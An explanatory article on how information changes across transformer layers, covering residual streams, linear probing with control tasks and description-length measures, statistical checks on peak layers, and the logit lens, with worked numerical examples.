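# How information changes from layer to layer in transformers, and how to find where it emerges

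## What a layer does and what it means for information to be there

A transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and most are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Small models have about a dozen layers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer changes the vectors, and researchers can record them at any depth to examine what information they contain. Researchers often report that a kind of information emerges at a particular depth, for example that grammar emerges in the early layers and the harmfulness of a request in the middle ones. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what a layer does to a vector and what it means for information to be "in" a vector.

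### One prompt through the stack

A transformer might receive the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", with each word as one token. The next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is the plural "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector at the fifth position reflects only the token "cabinet", and perhaps its place in the sequence, so it contains no information about "keys".

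The attention step of a layer, which consists of several heads running in parallel, can change that. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the vector at the current position. If a head gives "keys" a large weight when it computes the update for "cabinet", the information that the subject is plural can reach the fifth position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this movement of information between positions as the fundamental action of attention heads. They also show that the positions a head takes information from are separable from what it copies.

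The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time, so it can combine only information already at that position. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. For instance, it could compute "a plural verb comes next" from "the subject is plural" and "the noun phrase is complete".

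Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers, with h(0) as the embedding, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

The attention term depends on the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP term depends, in the usual design, on this position's vector with the attention output already added. The running vector is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. (Most current models also rescale the vector before each step. Elhage and colleagues leave this out of their account, since one can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.)

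After the last layer, the model normalises each position's vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and each row produces that token's score, called its logit. The prediction for the next word depends only on the logits at the fifth position, and the model favours "are" over "is" if "are" has the higher logit there.

### A shared format that nothing enforces

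Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A vector that layer 8 adds is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless some layer in between adds its negative. It is therefore useful to think in terms of a *direction in activation space*, the space of all possible hidden states. A direction is a vector w of length 1, and the dot product of w with a hidden state measures how far the state extends along it. If layer 8 marks a plural subject by adding a multiple of w, any later layer can read the mark with the same dot product. The unembedding is also linear, so even an early layer can raise the score of "are" by adding a vector along that token's row of the unembedding matrix.

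Training adjusts the weights to improve the final prediction and puts no direct constraint on the format of the hidden states in between. A layer may write whether the subject is singular or plural along a direction that only one attention head, four layers later, reads. Another layer may then erase it and write the conclusion along a different direction. Elhage and colleagues report hints of such erasure. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they would remove what they detect. They also point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates of a hidden state have no special significance.

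How many layers a format lasts is an empirical question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, compares the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate states, with a method that corrects for changes of format. The two agreed closely in the last several layers but diverged in earlier ones.

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare them by *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 20 of 80 are both at 25%. The Claude study numbers its layers from 0 to 100 for this reason. Two models may still do different work at the same relative depth.

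The information in a layer also depends on the model's stage of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A *post-trained model* has been trained further to act as an assistant. In the Claude study, post-training changed the intermediate states so that the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or safety concerns, showed up while the model was still processing the user's message. A depth measured in a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

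### Present, readable and used

"The hidden state at layer 12 contains the number of the subject" can mean any of these:

- *Present*: some procedure, however complicated, could recover the property from the state.
- *Readable*: a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can recover it.
- *Used*: the model's output depends on it.

The claim that information is present at a layer is much weaker than it sounds. The states of all positions at one layer are a fixed function of the states at the layer before, and a function cannot add information about its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain this with the data processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. They write, "New information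 is never added as we propagate forward in a model."

This also holds for facts stored in the weights. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" learned this fact in training, but once the weights are fixed, the prompt determines the answer. A state that encodes "Paris" therefore contains no more information about the prompt than the prompt itself.

The inequality allows information to be lost, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers almost surely lose none. Under mild assumptions, and with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same final state at the last position, and training by gradient descent does not change this. Someone can still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.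 They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm rebuilt 20-token prompts without error from the states of GPT-2 Small at a single layer. It works from left to right. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once the algorithm knows the earlier tokens, it can try candidates for the next one until the state matches. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and, in their most thorough setting, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

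Both methods need the model's weights and the states at every position. Given those, the whole text is present at every layer, and so is every property that can be computed from it. The question of which layer makes a property present is therefore trivial when all positions are considered together.

The inequality applies to all positions taken together, so the information at a single position can still increase. The vector at "cabinet" starts with no information about "keys" and can gain it through attention. In the strict sense, though, even this growth ends quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the two closest last-position states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They counted two states as a collision only if they were less than 0.000001 apart. A gap of 0.001 between vectors of 4,096 numbers is enough for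 the theorem, but a later layer may not be able to use it.

Readability does grow with depth, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines it exactly, relative to a family of permitted predictors. Usable information is the lowest average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that the family can reach without seeing the hidden state, minus the lowest it can reach when it sees the hidden state. This equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function, and measures linear readability if the family contains only linear classifiers.

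Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which contain all the information about the opponent's plans, though an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any. Alain and Bengio saw the same pattern in ResNet-50, an image classification network. They trained linear classifiers on the features at successive depths. The error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way, even though the information about the image could only stay the same or decrease.

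So "emerges at layer 12" usually means "becomes readable at layer 12", which depends on the classifier as well as the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus from earlier work on such classifiers that an expressive enough one recovers any property computable from the input, while the failure of a linear one shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point. A more powerful classifier can therefore make a property appear to emerge at an earlier layer of the same model.

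### The XOR example

A two-bit example shows how a property can become readable without new information arriving. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let the property be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The truth of a sentence with "not" has this form, because it depends on whether the underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates it, and neither alone determines it.

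A linear classifier answers 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. To get all four cases right it would need

- b ≤ 0, for the input (0, 0)
- w2 + b > 0, for (0, 1)
- w1 + b > 0, for (1, 0)
- w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, for (1, 1)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the first and last gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear classifier can classify all four inputs correctly. A linear classifier can get three right. For example, the rule "answer 1 when x1 + x2 is above 0.5" fails only on (1, 1).

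We now add one unit of the kind found in an MLP step, r = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| x1 | x2 | XOR | r | x1 + x2 − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is linear in x1, x2 and r, and it equals XOR in every row. Since r is computed from x1 and x2 alone, XOR could already be computed before r was added, but a linear probe would make it seem to "emerge" at this layer. If the four inputs are equally likely, the mutual information between the representation and XOR is 1 bit both before and after. The information usable by linear classifiers with a logistic output rises from 0 bits to 1, because without r they minimize log loss by predicting 50% for every input. The best accuracy a linear classifier can reach rises from 75% to 100%,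 so a curve over layers can look quite different depending on which score is plotted.

Minsky and Papert studied limits of this sort in 1969, examining which functions particular network designs could represent. Their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

### Readable but not used, and the reverse

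A model may not use a property that a probe can read from its hidden states. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe had found did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

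They repeated the test on template sentences with the same agreement problem as "The keys to the cabinet". Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, though these are tiny models. Interventions on the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, showed that the directions in the bracket geometry do help determine where attention goes. A finding that information is "not used" therefore applies only to the place and the type of intervention tested.

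Information can affect a model's output even when probes recover little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. Swapping middle-layer states at the objects' positions changed the model's count, though probes recovered little about the count from those states. In the final layer, the count was easy to read at those positions, but swapping the states did not change the model's answer.

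Part of the gap arises because the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on a single direction in the final state, the difference between the two words' rows of the unembedding matrix, while a probe can use any direction that works. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed subject number through the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and found that the hidden states encoded it before the model's output expressed it. A model can also fail to express a fully formed answer. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

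The methods therefore measure different things, and they can place the same property at different depths. In the cabinet example, a probe at each layer tests whether the subject's number can be read at the fifth position. A vocabulary readout such as the logit lens shows which next word the state there already favours. Similarity measures show how much the states changed between two layers, but not what changed. Finding out whether "are" depends on the plural mark at a given layer requires altering the mark there and checking whether the model switches to "is".

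## Training a probe at every layer

Most claims that some kind of information emerges at a particular layer are based on training one probe at each layer and plotting probe accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio introduced this method for image networks in 2016. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that two groups working on language arrived at it independently in the same year. Hewitt and Liang also argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given. This causes much of the trouble with layer curves, because a difference between two layers may have more to do with the probe than with the model.

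### Texts that differ in one respect

Training a probe starts with texts that have the property and texts that lack it. If the property is having a plural subject, the texts might include "The keys to the cabinets" and "The key to the cabinet". With only phrases like these, the last noun always matches the subject in number, so a probe could get every label right from the last word alone. Adding "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets" fixes this, because the last word then no longer predicts the label.

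More abstract properties need the same care. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how models represent jealousy. For each factor they had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of short scenes, with instructions to keep the domain, the relationship and the sentence structure identical and to change only that factor. In one set, for instance, the protagonist does badly while a peer excels, and the matching scene changes only that. They also made 200 pairs that differ only in the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, as a placebo. If the analysis had found that the weekday mattered to jealousy, something would have been wrong with the analysis. (They computed the difference between the average states of the two halves instead of training logistic probes, but texts like these suit either method.)

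Both texts in a matched pair should go into the same set, training or test, because they share almost every word. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) probed models that answer questions about images. The dataset had 2,400 synthetic scenes, each with several blurred or noisy versions and several questions. The researchers split the data by scene rather than by question, using 80% of the scenes for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If they had split the questions at random, a probe could have been tested on scenes it had learned to recognise in training.

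### One vector per text

A text of 20 tokens has 20 hidden states at every layer, but a probe for a property of the whole text takes one vector as input. The usual choices are the hidden state at the last token, the average of the hidden states over all tokens, and the hidden state at a fixed token from the template.

In a decoder-only model, only the last position can use the entire text, so it is the natural choice for "The keys to the cabinet". The model also predicts the next word there, so a property irrelevant to that prediction may fade in late layers. Averaging the states across positions suits properties that are spread through a text, such as its topic or language, but it dilutes local ones. If only one of 20 states encodes a property, its signal is a twentieth as large in the average.

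Chat models wrap each message in fixed template tokens. The one that closes the user's message is the same in every text, so its token embedding cannot differ between the two classes. A probe on this token performs at chance at layer 0, unless the texts differ in length and the model adds position to its embeddings. Any class information the probe finds at later layers must have arrived through attention.

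Each layer also has several vectors per token on which a probe can be trained. Most studies use the residual stream after the layer has added its attention and MLP outputs. Another option is the attention output alone, which shows only what the layer brought in from other positions. A third is the normalised input to the MLP, which is the residual stream just after the attention step, rescaled to a standard size.

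### Fitting the classifier

For a property with two values, the probe at layer l computes

p(y = 1 | h(l)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(l) + b)))

where w is a vector as long as the hidden state and b is a single number. Training leaves the language model untouched and looks for the w and b that minimise

average of −log p(correct label) + λ‖w‖²

For a property with more than two values, Alain and Bengio use softmax(Wh + b), where each row of W gives a score for one value and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. They point out that training this probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A gap between two layers' probe results therefore does not come from a lucky starting point in training.

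The penalty λ discourages large weights, which matters because hidden states contain so many numbers. A linear classifier on states of 4,096 numbers can fit any labelling of 1,000 texts, even a random one, as long as no state is an exact linear combination of the others. Accuracy on the training texts is then 100% at every layer, so only accuracy on held-out texts is informative.

The same weight penalty λ may not suit every layer. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and a probe on a layer with smaller activations needs larger weights to produce the same output, so the same λ penalizes it more. The remedy is to rescale every dimension at each layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using statistics from the training texts only, and to choose λ for each layer on validation texts. Otherwise, differences in activation scale may account for part of the curve.

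### Layer and component together

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, used this procedure in more than 144,000 evaluations. Close to 90,000 were on image models. The rest covered nine open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. At every layer they probed eight components, including those described above, and averaged each over the tokens of the text.

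The baseline was the residual stream after the last layer. It was compared with the highest accuracy found by varying only the layer, only the component, or both. Varying both raised average accuracy by between 2.0 points (Llama 3 1B) and 4.1 points (Qwen3 8B). Choosing the best layer but keeping the residual stream gave 39% of that gain on average. In eight of the nine models, the best combination used the normalised MLP input rather than the residual stream, and in Gemma 3 4B it used the output of the MLP's first matrix. The best layer was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the others.

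From this they derived a fixed rule for language models, which is to probe the normalised MLP input at 60% depth. Here is the average accuracy for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised MLP input, 60% depth | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
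| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Across all nine models, the rule improved on the baseline by 2.4 points, or 86% of the gain from an exhaustive search. Moving to 60% depth but still probing the residual stream gained only about half a point, so most of the improvement came from changing the component.

The reason the normalised input does so much better is less clear. It is a rescaled copy of the residual stream halfway through the layer, so it can contain little that the stream lacks. Odonnat and colleagues standardised the features of the image models, but they don't mention doing so in the text experiments, where they stopped fitting after at most 100 iterations. Normalisation also gives every token roughly equal weight in the average, which a few tokens with very large vectors could otherwise dominate. Some of the 2.4-point gap may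 therefore come from better scaling, and standardising the residual stream might reduce it.

The text probes also learned from only 8 to 16 examples per label, with ten repetitions, so the study measured how quickly a probe can pick up a property rather than how well it could do with plenty of data. The results behind the averages differ widely between tasks. At 60% depth, the residual stream beat the last layer by 8.9 points on a Polish sentiment task but lost to it by 4.7 on sorting tweets by topic. The range of 50% to 70% is a sensible place to start looking for a property nobody has probed before, but any particular property may be elsewhere.

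It also differs from Alain and Bengio's result for ResNet-50, where probe accuracy kept rising to the last layer. That network was trained on the same classification task that the probes performed. Odonnat and colleagues found the same contrast within one image model. Probes on the middle layers did best before the model was fine-tuned on data unlike its training images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. A language model's last layers serve to predict the next token, so there is no particular reason for sentiment or topic to be most readable there.

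### What a high score can hide

Suppose a probe for positive reviews reaches 90% accuracy at layer 17. The words alone may explain this if positive reviews contain "excellent" and negative ones "awful". If the same kind of classifier trained on word counts reaches 88%, the probe's 90% is weak evidence that the model has computed anything beyond which words appear. When the probes use averages over tokens, the layer 0 probe already provides nearly the same baseline. The average of the embeddings weights each word's vector by how often the word occurs, so a linear probe on it is in effect a linear classifier on word frequencies.

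A randomly initialised copy of the model is another useful baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained digit-recognition network and found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. A rise in probe accuracy over the first few layers may therefore come more from the architecture than from anything the model has learned.

Hewitt and Liang worried about memorisation. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, out of 45 tags. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without any information about the role the word plays in the sentence. To measure how much memorising a probe can do, Hewitt and Liang give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabel the whole corpus accordingly.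 If "walk" draws "adjective", every "walk" is an adjective. A probe can only learn this *control task* by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, and the difference between them, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably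 raise selectivity.

The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "ends like a plural" and "is a proper noun" separately, then combined them into a tag that the model itself had not computed.

Their most relevant result for layers compares ELMo's first and second. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer, 97.2% against 96.6%, but more selective on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this helps the probe there. The probe also reached 96.3% on the output of an untrained network run on ELMo's word vectors, so judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of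 speech.

The control task also depends on the representation, so Barez and colleagues go somewhat too far in reading high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the property with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective one tested, but a comparison with random models pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the high score to the random tags being a function of the word, which the model's states contain. Low selectivity at a layer can mean that the probe has too much capacity, or only that the layer still keeps words easy to tell apart.

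When a probe predicts a property of whole texts, the control's random labels have to depend on something that recurs across texts, such as the topic, the template or the position. If every text gets its own coin toss, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, and the control stays at 50% at every layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can read position. Another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, so that only position remains informative. Probes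 trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, with an AUROC higher by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

### How much effort the probe needs

Probes trained on two layers can reach the same final accuracy even when the labels are far easier to extract from one layer than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

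In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. For the first block of t labels with K possible values she has no probe yet, so each label costs log2 K bits. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block, at a cost of −log2 p for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on both blocks, she sends the third, and so on:

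L = t·log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A layer from which the probe learns quickly gives a short code.

In a simplified example, probes at two layers learn to classify 1,000 texts with two equally likely labels. Both end up 90% accurate, with 90% confidence in every prediction, so the accuracy curve would show the two layers as equal. A label takes 1 bit to encode while a probe is at chance, and 0.47 bits on average once it is 90% accurate. If one probe is at chance for the first 50 texts and 90% accurate after that, its code takes 50 + 950 × 0.47, or about 496 bits. If the other needs 500 texts to reach 90%, its code takes 500 + 500 × 0.47, or about 735 bits.

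Voita and Titov also tried a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and the message length depends on how precisely she has to specify them. The two codes gave consistent results. The real tags needed only a small probe, while the random tags needed a large one, even where the accuracies were close. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses the method.

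On the same ELMo layers, the measures disagree about which one is better for parts of speech:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Accuracy, probe with two hidden layers | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Online code, real tags | 96 kbit | 115 kbit |
| Online code, random tags | 515 kbit | 717 kbit |

The first layer ranks higher for part-of-speech tagging by accuracy and code length, but the second ranks higher by selectivity. Accuracy is nearly the same at both layers, at 97.5% for the first and 97.3% for the second, while the code for the real tags is 20% longer at the second. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict. A probe can learn the tags with less effort from the first layer, and part of the reason may be that it can use the identities of the words. Anyone who reports a single layer for parts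 of speech therefore has to specify which measure they used.

### New topics and other layers

A probe can pass all these checks and still depend on cues that hold only for the topics in its training set. If a collection of reviews covers films, restaurants and phones, a random split puts all three topics in both the training and test sets. The researcher can instead train on films and restaurants and test on phones, then repeat with each of the other topics held out. A large fall in accuracy means that the probe relied on cues specific to the topics it was trained on.

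Such a test can also change which layer looks best. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images, tested them on corrupted ones, and found that the best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. This result is from image models and may not carry over to text, but it is a good reason to redraw the curve on held-out topics before choosing a layer.

Two layers can give equal probe accuracy but store the property in different ways. A researcher can test for this by training a probe at layer 14 and applying it, without retraining, at layer 20. If it still works, the direction it found still separates the classes after six more layers have added to the residual stream. If it fails but a probe trained at layer 20 succeeds, the model has moved the property to another direction between the two layers. Repeating the test for every pair of layers gives a square table, in which a block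 of high scores shows a range of layers that store the property in the same way. The researcher should standardise the states separately at each layer. AUROC is safer than accuracy here, because an overall shift in the scores can make the threshold b wrong even when the direction w still separates the classes well.

### The BERT pipeline

The best-known claim from layer-by-layer probing is about BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Unlike decoder-only models, BERT reads text in both directions. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick argued that its layers follow the order in which older language software processed a sentence: parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. Fedzechkina and colleagues cited the paper in 2026 for the idea that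 different types of information peak in different layers.

The ordering does not come from the peaks of separate probes. For each layer l, Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on a learned weighted average of layers 0 to l. The gain from adding layer l is Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l−1), and the *expected layer* is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

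They also computed the average layer number under the weights that the probe learned when it could use all layers. Both statistics compress a whole curve into one number. With invented scores for a model of four layers, it is easy to see what can go wrong:

| Layers available to the probe | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 80 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Coreference | 50 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 85 |

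The gains for parts of speech are 14, 1, 1 and 1, so the expected layer is (14 + 2 + 3 + 4)/17 = 1.4. For coreference they are 10, 15, 10 and 0, which gives 2.0. Parts of speech come first, as in the pipeline. But coreference reaches its best score at layer 3 and parts of speech reach theirs at layer 4, so ranking the tasks by where they score best would reverse the order.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not clearly support a separation by layer. The order in which properties emerge depends on the measure, and they found stronger regularities when they accounted for token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. On average, simple grammatical properties still tend to gain most of their readability in earlier layers than properties that span a sentence,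 but this does not mean that BERT finishes one stage before it begins the next.

### A peak or a plateau

Even with a good probe and the right measure, a layer may score highest only because of which texts happened to be in the test set. Suppose a 32-layer model is tested on 500 texts. Accuracy peaks at 90% at layer 17, and the other layers from 14 to 20 all score 89%. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points. The true accuracy at layer 17 could easily be anywhere from 87.4% to 92.6%, about two standard errors either way.

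This alone does not show that the one-point lead is noise, because all layers are tested on the same 500 texts. If a text is ambiguous, the probes at every layer tend to get it wrong, which does not affect the differences between layers. The layers should therefore be compared text by text. Suppose layer 17 is right and layer 14 wrong on 15 texts, and the reverse holds on 10. The other 475 texts don't help determine which layer is better. The difference is 5 texts, or 1 point, and its standard error is about √(15 + 10)/500, also 1 point. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points, so pairing nearly halves it, but the lead is still no larger than the standard error. An exact test on the 25 disagreements (McNemar's test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10) gives a p-value of 0.42.

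This peak would not be statistically significant however the disagreements were distributed. Even in the most favourable case, where layer 17 gets five extra texts right and loses none, the p-value is 0.06.

Layer 17's one-point peak could also come from picking the best of several similar layers. Suppose that all seven layers from 14 to 20 are equally good and that any two of them disagree on 25 of the 500 texts. The best of the seven can then be expected to beat the average of the other six by about 1.1 points by chance alone, so the peak is consistent with a flat curve. The result is therefore better described as a range: the property is readable at about 89% to 90% accuracy from layer 14 to layer 20, or 44% to 63% of the depth.

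Searching more widely makes the problem worse. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers with eight components each, which gives 288 places to probe. If they were all equally good, and disagreed as often as in the example, the top scorer on a single set of 500 texts would score about 2 points above its true accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues call their best combinations "oracle" results because they picked them by test accuracy. The inflation is much smaller in their study because they average over 24 tasks. Their 60% rule has a milder form of the same weakness, because they derived it from the same models and tasks they then scored it on.

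A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the layer, component, position and λ on validation texts, then scoring only that choice on the test texts, and only once. Voita and Titov make a similar point about Hewitt and Liang's accuracies, which come from the same development set used to decide when to stop training the probe. If there are too few texts for a separate validation set, a researcher can divide the data into five parts, choose the layer by cross-validation on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. If the five rounds choose layers 15, 19, 17, 14 and 18, that is good evidence of a plateau.

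The standard error above leaves out the noise from the choice of training texts. Retraining the probes on several random samples, as the text benchmark does in its ten repetitions, helps to measure this noise. Locating a peak to within a layer or two takes far more data than most studies use. A researcher needs about 3,900 test texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference between two layers whose probes disagree on 5% of texts.

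## Reading a layer in the model's own vocabulary

A probe can only find a property that the researcher chose and labelled in advance. The *logit lens* needs no labels and no training, because it uses the model's own unembedding matrix. It treats a hidden state from the middle of the stack as if it were the final one and computes the next-token prediction that would follow:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

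Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The technique dates from 2020 and was first used on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes GPT-2's intermediate predictions as converging fairly steadily on the final one. In other models, the readout can be nonsense at most layers.

### Paris, Rome and "the"

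We can show how to read the lens with a model that has three tokens in its vocabulary and two numbers in each hidden state. The prompt is "The capital of France is". The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". Without normalisation, each token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding row and the hidden state.

| After layer | State | Logits: Paris, Rome, the | Probabilities | Entropy |
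|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 15%, 15%, 69% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 1.14 bits |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 88%, 12%, 0.1% | 0.54 bits |

The readout goes from "the" to a tie between Paris and Rome, and then to Paris. The most common way to summarise such a table is by the rank of the final answer, which here goes from joint second to joint first to first. In a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more, you can see progress in the rank that you would miss by looking only at the top token, since an answer can climb from 20,000th place to fifth without reaching the top.

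Entropy, −Σ p·log2 p, measures how widely the probability is spread. It hardly changes between layers 1 and 2, even though the top token does, so it indicates confidence but gives little information about which token is most probable. Belrose and colleagues also use *prediction depth*, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Here it is 3, because the top tokens are tied at layer 2.

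### How much of a score comes from one layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, each final logit splits into one term for the embedding and one per layer:

logit(Paris) = w·h(0) + Σ w·(output of layer l)

where w is the row for "Paris". This is *direct logit attribution*. In the example, layer 2 adds (1.5, 1.5) and layer 3 adds (2, 0). The final logit of 3 for Paris is made up of −0.5 from the state after layer 1, 1.5 from layer 2 and 2 from layer 3.

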